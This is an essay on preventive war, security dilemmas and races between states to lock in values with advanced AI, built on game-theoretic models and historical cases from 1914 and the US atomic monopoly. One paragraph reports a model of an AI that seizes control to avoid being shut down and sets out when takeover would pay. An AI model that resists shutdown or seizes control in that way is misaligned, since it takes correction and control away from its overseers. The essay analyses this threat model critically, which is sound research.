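For an ordinary shift in power, the destruction war causes can restrain B even more strongly. In a version of Fearon's model where B makes the offers, Powell finds that if war destroys a fifth of all future benefits and both sides are very patient, B has reason to attack only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. This is because A could take more from B later only by fighting a destructive war of its own, which limits what it can demand. After a lock-in, A could take everything without fighting. B would therefore gain from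 attacking beforehand, even if war destroyed half of all future benefits, as long as it had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning and suffered no other losses.

How B plans to fight affects both its likely losses and its chance of success. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) argues that declining states tend to attack if they have a strategy of manoeuvre aimed at a quick victory, and to let the shift pass peacefully if they expect to have to wear the enemy down. Lee compared this theory with three others across twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. These cases make the theory plausible but are too few to settle the matter. If Lee is right, having a fast way to cripple a rival's project with few losses would make a preventive attack more likely than having a large army would.

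The lock-in example also makes the strong assumption that winning gives B everything for ever. If victory only restored a balance in which each side got half, it would be worth 10 instead of 20, and B would need a 20 per cent chance of success rather than 10 per cent. If it only delayed A's lock-in by five periods, B would need a chance of about 38 per cent, even if it enjoyed the whole benefit in the meantime. A delay of one period would not justify war even if B were certain to win. B would also gain little from stopping A if a third power with equally unwelcome values were close behind.

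However, leaving A alone may be expensive too. Powell describes a further motive for war, which arises when one side can deter the other only by paying for a large military forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose B gets half of every benefit as long as it prevents A's lock-in, but has to spend 0.1 per period to do so. Peace is then worth 8 to B. If B has an even chance of winning and c is 1, war is worth 9, so B attacks even though its deterrent works.

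### When B cannot tell how close A is

So far B has known that A would lock in its values next period. A real government would have to guess. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war over it less likely.

Suppose B believes there is a probability q that A is about to lock in its values and leave B nothing. If A isn't close to doing so, B keeps half of every benefit, and that half is worth 10. If A is close, B gets only today's benefit of 1. Waiting is therefore worth 10 − 9q to B. If B has an even chance of winning and attacking lowers its payoff by 1, B attacks when q is above 11 per cent. If attacking lowers its payoff by 5, q has to be above 56 per cent. If attacking lowers its payoff by 1 but B has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, q has to be above 78 per cent.

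Uncertainty therefore makes B much less likely to attack when war looks very damaging or hard to win, but only slightly less likely when B expects to win with few losses. Patell and Guest think rivals of the United States would probably remain quite uncertain about its intentions and its prospects of dominance, so reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

Uncertainty about a rival's military investments can also cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can see these investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters governments from making them.

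The lock-in example shows why this would work. If A expects 10 from continued peace and 9 from a war, it has no reason to start a project that B would see and attack. But if A keeps the project hidden until the lock-in, it gets half of today's benefit and everything afterwards, which is worth 19.5. Starting the project in secret is therefore better for A than peace if its chance of keeping the secret is more than about one in ten.

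B knows that A faces this temptation, so finding no evidence of a secret project doesn't reassure it much. Debs and Monteiro find that states in B's position may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming. B may therefore attack even if A has no secret project, because A can't easily prove that it has none.

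## The security dilemma when rivals fear each other's values

Even if A hid nothing, B might not be able to tell what A's preparations were for. The schools, police and AI systems that protect a way of life at home could also help to impose it abroad. This is a form of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. He thought it arose because groups have no common authority to protect them from one another.

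Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) contrasts relations between states with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it was a danger to Germany whether or not Britain wished Germany any harm.

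Leaders make the problem worse when they assume everyone knows their intentions are good. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection to the treaty would prove that the Soviet Union was planning an attack. People who are sure their values are right may be especially prone to this mistake, because they can't see why a decent person would fear those values.

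### Attack, defence and how to tell them apart

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, states can usually avoid an arms race. If a state does better with the forces it has by waiting than by striking first, a crisis is less likely to become a war.

The other is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns can't cross a border, but a tank can defend a country or invade one. When the two look different, states that only want to keep what they have can recognise each other, and they get some warning if a neighbour starts to prepare an attack. Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

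| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **They look alike** | Doubly dangerous: the safest course is to attack | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods of history came closest to the case in which defenders have the advantage but states can't easily tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 resembled the case in which preparations are just as hard to tell apart but attackers have the advantage, largely because its leaders believed that this advantage was big.

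### Does entrenchment at home look like preparation for conquest?

Values can spread by persuasion as well as by force, and some countries are much more exposed to persuasion than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, a revolution on the Continent did not threaten Britain's rulers because it would not set off unrest in England, but it would encourage people in Austria who wanted to overturn the existing order. Austria could protect its own system only by interfering with its neighbours, so the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states. Jervis describes this as a search for an "ideological buffer zone".

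A might lose this need if it entrenched its values at home. If foreign ideas could no longer unsettle its institutions, A could ignore what its neighbours believed, much as a country behind strong forts can ignore a neighbour's army.

But forts also free an army to go elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because they would realise that France could no longer enter German territory. Likewise, if A no longer had to worry about dissent at home, it could put more effort into changing B, and B could no longer answer A's propaganda with its own. Similarly, when nuclear rivals are restrained from attacking because their own cities are exposed, either side threatens the other by building a shield over its cities.

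How threatening entrenchment looks to B depends on what A entrenches. An unamendable clause about how A chooses its own government does B no harm, unless the constitution also commits A to spreading its system. A school curriculum is more ambiguous, because it might teach children to value their own institutions or to regard B's as an evil they have a duty to end, but B can at least check by reading the textbooks.

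AI systems are the hardest to judge, because a system that persuades A's citizens to stay loyal could probably persuade B's citizens to change sides. B might look for capacity beyond what A needs at home. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, reasoned this way in January 1939, when he said Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked why it wanted more weapons. However, Jervis notes that new railways and roads alarm a neighbour most when they have no commercial value. Large computing centres have plenty of commercial value, so B would learn little from seeing A build them.

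Entrenchment could reassure B in one respect. Jervis points out that a peaceful government can't bind its successors, so its neighbours have to worry about who will come next. If A could permanently commit itself to leaving others alone, and B could verify this, B would no longer have that worry. But B would first need to know which values A was making permanent, and this could be hard because the methods for entrenching peaceful and hostile values might look the same.

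### Is it still a dilemma if one side wants to expand?

In the 1990s the political scientist Randall Schweller objected that theories of the security dilemma leave out the aggressor. If all states only wanted to be safe, none would have anything to fear. But if one really wants to expand, its neighbours are right to arm, and the result is an ordinary conflict of aims rather than a misunderstanding, as it was between Hitler's Germany and the countries it attacked.

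In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser defends Jervis's claim that states with "fundamentally compatible goals" can end up at war. He replies to Schweller that fear requires only the possibility of an aggressor. States can't be sure of each other's intentions, so a peaceful state may arm against a neighbour that is just as peaceful. Glaser also argues that a state can be both greedy and insecure, and that threatening such a state may make it more dangerous.

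Andrew Kydd, who thinks that states that only want security seldom fight each other, concedes more to Schweller. He argues in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* that such states reveal their motives by how they treat minorities and weaker neighbours, as well as by which weapons they buy. If Kydd is right, B can learn a lot about A from how A treats people who can't resist it. But A's past behaviour might be a poor guide to what it would do once nobody could resist it.

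Some conflicts would remain even if rivals understood each other better. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, calls a security dilemma "deep" if both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but no available arrangement could make both safe. A and B would be in this position if each could prevent the other's lock-in only by achieving its own first. Neither would be greedy or mistaken about the other, so Schweller's objection would not apply. The objection would apply if either wanted its values to govern everyone.

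### Three kinds of actor

Some actors may be content with their own sphere, while others may want their values to prevail everywhere. A third kind would impose its values on others only to stop a rival from doing the same.

Suppose each actor controls half the world and can either hold back or try to impose its values on the other half. The numbers here are invented. An actor scores 10 points if its own values govern everywhere and 0 if its rival's do. It loses 1 point if it imposes its values on a rival that holds back. If both try, each loses 2 points in the struggle and has an even chance of winning, so its expected score is 3.

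| Kind of actor | Both hold back | Only this actor tries | Both try | Only the rival tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with its own sphere | 10 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Wants its values everywhere | 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Would impose them only to stop the rival | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The contented actor and the reluctant one both want to be left alone in their own half, and differ only in whether they can defend it. The contented actor can hold off an attack, but loses 2 in payoff by doing so. The reluctant one would lose everything if it stayed at home and was attacked, so it attacks if it expects an attack.

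Two contented actors keep the peace whatever they suspect about each other. Two reluctant actors are in an assurance game. By Schelling's rule, each can hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 25 per cent. Two actors that each want their values everywhere are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with a payoff of 3 when they could have had 5 by holding back.

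Mixed pairs fit neither name. If one actor wants its values everywhere and the other is reluctant, the first attacks regardless, and the second attacks because it can predict this. A reluctant actor can live safely beside a contented one only if it knows its neighbour is contented. An actor that wants its values everywhere would do worse by attacking a contented neighbour, because the attack would fail and leave it with 4 (its own half minus the loss from attacking) instead of the 5 it would get by holding back.

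The prospect of a worldwide lock-in is dangerous because it can push contented actors into aggression. B may not want to govern anyone else, but if A could entrench its values everywhere, B could no longer protect its own sphere by staying inside it. Jervis says the security dilemma is at its worst when states can become secure only by expanding, because states that want no more than they have must then behave like aggressors.

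On Jervis's reading of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was an actor of the second kind and the United States one of the third. Soviet leaders wanted communism to advance for its own sake and thought history required it. American leaders would have been happy to keep things as they were, but they didn't believe the Soviet Union would let them, so they tried to reduce its influence wherever they could, which in practice was hard to distinguish from expansion. But Soviet leaders were unwilling to risk what they already had, and the archives open by 2001 had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. An actor that wants its values everywhere can therefore still be cautious if attacking would probably do it enough harm.

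Much also depends on how much such an actor values governing only part of the world. In the table it gets 5 from governing half the world, because it cares equally about both halves. If it cares mostly about its own people, its half might be worth 9.5. It would then prefer peace to an easy conquest, and the game would become an assurance game. But if it can't bear the existence of the rival's values anywhere, half the world might be worth only 2. It would then prefer even a damaging struggle, worth 3, to permanent coexistence, and no treaty that divides the world could satisfy it.

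The distance between the two sets of values matters just as much. Suppose the two ways of life are so similar that living under the rival's values is worth 9 to each side. An actor that cares about the whole world gets 9.5 from coexistence and 9 from an easy conquest, so it has no reason to attack. If the rival attacks, giving in is worth 9 and fighting is worth 7.5, so the actor has no reason to resist either. A greater distance raises both what an actor can win and what it can lose. Permanence raises the stakes further, but it would matter little to two sides that agreed about almost everything.

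The feared rival could be another state, a faction at home that might use AI to entrench itself, or the AI itself. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that people may shut down and that can seize control to prevent this. If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent per period and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each, it gains by seizing control if it loses less than about 49 periods' worth of reward in doing so. Saklakov describes the confrontation as an assurance game with two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both attack. But the peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI would be worse off fighting, because otherwise people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. The model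 may overstate the AI's incentive to fight, because it assumes that an attempted takeover always succeeds. Saklakov also warns, without modelling it, that human factions may race to control an AI because they fear each other's use of it.

### Do leaders fear rivals with more distant values?

Mark Haas's *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) argues that leaders see a rival as more threatening the further its political principles are from their own. One reason is that a successful foreign regime encourages people at home who want to copy it. In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), John Owen counts more than two hundred occasions in the past five centuries when a state used force to promote or preserve a particular kind of regime in another country. Many of them fall in periods when rival creeds had followers on both sides of a border, as Catholicism and Protestantism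 did after the Reformation. Catholics and Protestants agreed about a great deal, so the distance that matters is the perceived one.

The early Cold War fits this pattern. Jervis finds that until the Korean War, American officials feared that local communists would come to power in Western Europe through elections, subversion and unrest, and did not really expect the Soviet army to invade. Their fear rose and fell with conditions in Western Europe at least as much as with Soviet strength. Stalin had a similar worry, since he knew that contact with Westerners would weaken his own people's faith in communism.

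Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, reply that the United States and the Soviet Union would have feared each other whatever they believed, because they were the two strongest states. The French writer Raymond Aron called them "enemies by position". They had been allies against Hitler despite their opposed ideologies, and the Soviet Union and China later became enemies although both were communist. Realists can also explain many of Owen's cases without ideology, because a state that installs a friendly government next door gains an ally.

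Jervis answers that the world was divided between two powers partly because they were hostile to each other. Each mobilised its resources and gathered allies after the quarrel began, and neither thought at the start that only two powers mattered. He also thinks it is no coincidence that the Cold War ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics is a class struggle. But the Soviet Union was also growing weaker at the time, so its last years can't show which change mattered more.

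B probably learns different things from A's power and A's values. A's power determines whether A could harm B, and A's values affect whether it would want to and how bad its rule would be. American leaders never feared Britain's nuclear weapons as they feared the Soviet Union's, although British weapons could also have destroyed American cities.

Realists would still advise B to watch a powerful friend, because friends can change. Lock-in would weaken that argument, since a friend whose values could no longer change would remain a friend. Until lock-in happens, B has to guess who will be governing A when A's values become permanent.

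## Locking in one's own values before the rival does

B does not have to attack A to prevent A's lock-in, because it can try to entrench its own values first. Such a race needs no attack, and B's government can present it as ordinary research. B can therefore wait, strike or race:

| | Waiting | Striking | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost now** | Low | War, or the risk of it | Money, talent and safety |
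| **Visibility** | A can't be sure that B is really waiting | Obvious if B uses force, less so if it uses sabotage | A may see the computing centres but not their purpose |
| **Can B change its mind?** | Yes, until A finishes | Not after the blow lands | Yes, until B finishes |
| **When it succeeds** | A holds back, fails or shares power | B stops A's project and keeps it from recovering | B finishes first and keeps control of its system |

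If B wins the race to lock in its own values, the result is permanent for everyone, including B, whereas a strike may only delay A. Racing can therefore be the more drastic way of acting first, even though it looks milder.

Whether B does better to strike or race depends heavily on how far behind it is. In the earlier example, all future benefits were worth 20, and B got 1 if it waited for A's lock-in. Suppose a war would subtract 5 from B's benefits and a race would subtract 1. If B has a 30 per cent chance of success either way, striking is worth 1 and racing is worth 5. If B is so far behind that it has only a 5 per cent chance of finishing first, racing is worth 0, which is less than waiting, and striking is B's best option if its chance of winning a war is above 30 per cent.

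Finishing first may not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a decisive strategic advantage may require a lead of many steps in AI capability, not just one.

### How racing brings an attack closer

By racing, A can push B towards an attack even if A only wants to stay ahead. In the earlier example of shifting power, B waited when its chance of winning a war fell slowly but attacked before a sudden drop. If A does five periods' work in one, B faces the sudden drop instead of the slow decline.

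B also has less time to find out what A is doing or to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race rewards secrecy, so B's information gets worse as its deadline approaches. If A then starts to expect an attack, it has reason to hide more and finish sooner, which leaves B even less time. B's racing shortens A's time in the same way.

A large lead doesn't solve this problem. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rivals will keep pace if they can steal the leader's work, and will have more reason to attack if they can't. A rival that expects to win has no reason to attack, but it can expect to win only if the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

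The feedback can start even if only one side believes there is a race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the idea that China is racing. They warn that China may feel forced to race if that idea takes hold.

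### Why racers accept more danger

An actor that hurries to build a system to entrench its values may lose control of it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

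A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, at

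s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

When there are two teams and μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes hardly any precautions.

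Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some people may feel that way about a rival's permanent rule. If the first formula still holds when e is 2, each of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

### Does a shared catastrophe restrain the racers?

Fear of mutual destruction helped to restrain the nuclear powers, so the fear of losing control of a superintelligence might restrain racers too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't. In his model, a system worth V is ready to deploy and stays under control with probability π. If it doesn't, both sides lose D. The leader pays a cost, I, to deploy the system, and the follower gets a share, S, of its value. Their payoffs are

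leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead as soon as

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

But leading has a positive value only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy a system even though they expect a net loss. Suppose S is 0, π is 80 per cent, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The players deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 262.5. If V is 100, leading is worth −130 and following −200, so each side tries to lead. Raising D makes both results worse but does not change the choice.

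Nuclear deterrence works differently because a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Tan sets the value of waiting in that case at 0. With the same numbers, a first strike would then be worthwhile only if the prize were above 262.5, and this threshold rises with D.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose B thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and A's only 70 per cent. The difference adds 100 to what B expects to gain by leading, and would add more if D were larger. But if V is 100 and B instead gives A's system a 90 per cent chance, B prefers to let A go first.

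Katzke and Futerman believe that states can rationally hold back from racing to build advanced AI. They assume that racing could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or a seizure of power at home by the few people who command it. If so, a state does worse by racing against a rival that holds back than by holding back too. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game.

In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side it leaves behind gets 0. By Schelling's rule, each side can hold back even if it thinks there is an 88 per cent chance that the other will race. That figure is so high because being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If being left behind is worth −50 instead, as it might be under a permanent lock-in, each side can hold back only if it thinks the chance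 is about 14 per cent or less.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is still rational. Suppose American leaders think that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of developing it if the United States holds back. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would hold back if they thought China's chance was below 10 per cent.

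Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but the payoffs they assign do not make restraint stable. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 to account for its dangers, but each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival's choice, and they are unsure whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would.

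### When a front-runner or a laggard would pause

States may not be equally close to superintelligence. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a front-runner and a laggard would each choose to pause. In their model, a state values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − W, and losing control is a loss of C for everyone. A state that races keeps control with probability s, which they set at 85 per cent, and a state that pauses always keeps control.

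Let q be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. Racing improves a state's odds against a pausing rival, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ Wq(1 − e^−B) / (1 − s) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two formulas give these values of C:

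| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Front-runner with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard with a 27% chance | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If C is 1, the laggard races whatever the front-runner does, so the front-runner races too. If C is 3, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. If C is 5, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too.

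The laggard is harder to restrain because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. If the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning and C is 2, it pauses even though the laggard keeps racing.

More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for two equal rivals fall to 0.8 and 2.2. Pausing also depends on how harmful governments believe losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues think expert warnings, polls and summits since 2023 show that concern about losing control is spreading, but a government can take the danger seriously and still care more about winning.

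### Which assumption decides between the models

Tan's result depends mainly on the assumption that waiting doesn't change the risk. In his model, a player that waits lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if two equal rivals both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. It falls to about 12 per cent if one pauses, because the careful side might still win, and to zero if both pause.

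Holding back is rational if

reduction in risk from holding back × cost of catastrophe > gain from leading.

A bad enough catastrophe will always make the left-hand side larger than the right if the reduction is more than zero, but Tan assumes that it is zero, in which case the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Roussel and colleagues probably overstate the reduction, since they assume that a pause is perfectly safe and that a state can pause and still win.

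Tan's assumptions about safety research imply that a joint delay would help. If a certain period of research gives an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, twice as long gives 96 per cent. But his players cannot choose a joint delay. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which states choose before the race begins, and restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. So restraint may be rational early on but not once a rival is certain to deploy.

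The incentive to race also depends on what the follower receives. In Tan's model, nobody would race if the follower received half the prize, but a share much below half is not enough. In the example above, the follower must receive about 49 per cent to close the suicide region. If one side locked in its values for the whole world, the other would receive much less than that.

People also disagree about whether defeat is worse than catastrophe. When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Others during the Cold War said "better dead than Red". A government that takes the second view will race at a much higher risk of losing control than one that agrees with Compton.

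The risk that the winner loses control has less effect by itself on either side's decision to continue. If both sides would run the same risk and waiting can't reduce it, a higher risk gives neither much reason to stop.

### What a racer gives up

Racing to lock in values has a further drawback: B can entrench only what it believes when it finishes. Suppose B's citizens disagree about how to treat animals and expect to argue about it for another fifty years. If B wins in five years, it settles the question with the beliefs it has then. B may have entered the race to protect its citizens' freedom to work out their own values, but winning this way would end that freedom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum briefly raise this danger, noting that reckless development could lock in values that leave the world permanently worse than it could have been.

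Faster technology does not necessarily make people reflect faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can improve political debate, but argue that laws, institutions and cultures still need time to change, and that public deliberation needs openness. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would produce superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. B might therefore lock in the values of a few officials or engineers rather than those of its citizens.

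B might hope to win first and reflect afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to slow down and do safety work properly. Reflecting afterwards would require a large lead, which gives the rival more reason to attack. B could also entrench a procedure for changing its values, such as voting, but it would have to design that procedure in a hurry. Whoever controlled the system would have to let the procedure overrule them.

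An actor that doubts its own values has less reason to race to lock them in, or to strike first. An actor that is sure of its values may race whatever its rival does, so a race is likely to attract the actors who have questioned their values least. A more doubtful actor that recognises such a rival then has reason to race too.

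## Past preventive wars and fears of permanent political defeat

No government has yet raced to lock in its values for the whole world, so nobody can check these models against a real case. But many governments have watched a rival grow stronger, and a few groups have believed they were about to lose their way of life permanently.

### How often fear starts a war

Preemptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. Only three of the 67 wars between states that he examined, going back to 1816, met this test: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

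Researchers find preventive motives much more often. Levy's article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) draws on many historians who thought fear of decline had contributed to a war. Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that great wars typically begin when the strongest military power expects a deep decline that it can't reverse. According to *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, the two types together made up between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share was at most 18 per cent before 1900 and at least 30 per cent after 1945.

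The range is wide because researchers disagree about how important the motive has to be and what the attacker has to fear. Levy, in *Preventive War*, can think of no war for which fear of decline was a sufficient cause, and he considers the label "preventive war" misleading if that fear was only one of several necessary causes. He counts only fear of losing military power relative to the rival. Others also count fear of losing prestige or of an international order collapsing, which gives them more cases.

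Reiter counts the First World War as preemptive, while Copeland counts it as preventive. Both have evidence, because German leaders worried about Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 and about how strong Russia would be in 1917. Governments that simply want to conquer a neighbour also have good reason to claim they fear it, which makes every count of such wars less reliable.

None of these counts includes cases in which a government feared decline but did not attack. So although 29 per cent of wars began this way, we can't infer from that figure how often fear of decline leads to war.

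### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so the railways threatened the plan. Levy notes that German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to beat Russia and France together.

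The decline looked permanent because Russia had more than twice Germany's population and a fast-growing industry. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, reportedly doubted that it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. He and his colleagues feared that Germany would lose its rank as a great power and perhaps some of its territory, but they did not expect Russia to permanently abolish the German way of life.

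Historians still argue about whether this fear caused the war. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer claimed that German leaders had used the crisis to bid for dominance in Europe. His evidence included a list of war aims that the chancellor approved in September 1914, but aims written after the fighting started are weak evidence of why it started. Gerhard Ritter replied that fear and miscalculation had driven Germany's leaders. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among all the powers. Jack Snyder has argued that leaders in several capitals preferred war in 1914 to war later, but Levy questioned this claim in 2015.

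German leaders' fear of losing a future war is well documented, but ambition may also have motivated them. According to a later account by the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should start a preventive war while it could still win. But in July German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would get the blame. A war with a preventive motive can therefore look preemptive.

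Instead of going to war, Germany could have kept enlarging its army, as it had in 1913, tried harder to separate Russia from France, or accepted being one strong country among several. The Russian Empire collapsed in 1917, the year Germany's generals had dreaded. The war caused much of that collapse, so the collapse doesn't prove their forecast wrong. But Germany lost the war a year later, and with it the monarchy and most of its army.

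### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Officials knew that this would not last, and some wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended in 1947 that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the board's recommendation for President Truman's attention. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college for recommending a preventive war in an interview.

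American officials feared a surprise atomic attack and, beyond that, a world under Soviet control. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, called Soviet domination of Europe and Asia unacceptable even if the Soviet Union achieved it by political means. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1999) points out in *Making Grand Strategy* that *NSC 68* assumed the two systems could not coexist peacefully and the world would need a single order, on either Soviet or American terms. This is close to a fear of lock-in. The danger also seemed near, since the paper estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954.

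The United States did not attack partly because an attack might not have worked. Gentile describes an official 1949 study that estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the population more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States could have done terrible damage but probably could not have won quickly, which is what matters most in a preventive attack.

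Many Americans also thought preventive war would be wrong. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile warns that Truman was applying a later theory of deterrence to the late 1940s, and that the plans of the time were for winning a war.

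NSC 68, a National Security Council paper, also proposed an alternative to preventive war that seemed good enough, which was to build up such superior strength that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a fight. It treated negotiation in the meantime mainly as a tactic to win public support and reduce the immediate risk of war. By the time the military build-up had taken effect in late 1952, Truman was about to leave office. Rauch's *Learning From Ike* describes Truman's successor, Eisenhower, as categorically opposed to preventive war by 1954. Trachtenberg finds that the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of that year.

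Scholars dispute how close the United States came to a preventive war. Trachtenberg's earlier article on the period, *A "Wasting Asset"*, argued that officials took the closing window very seriously. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) discussed his later book and praised him for admitting that the documents had changed his mind about how common preventive thinking was. But two of the reviewers thought he now gave it slightly too much weight. Jervis doubts more generally that leaders follow policies as consistent as the ones Trachtenberg finds, because they often improvise under pressure.

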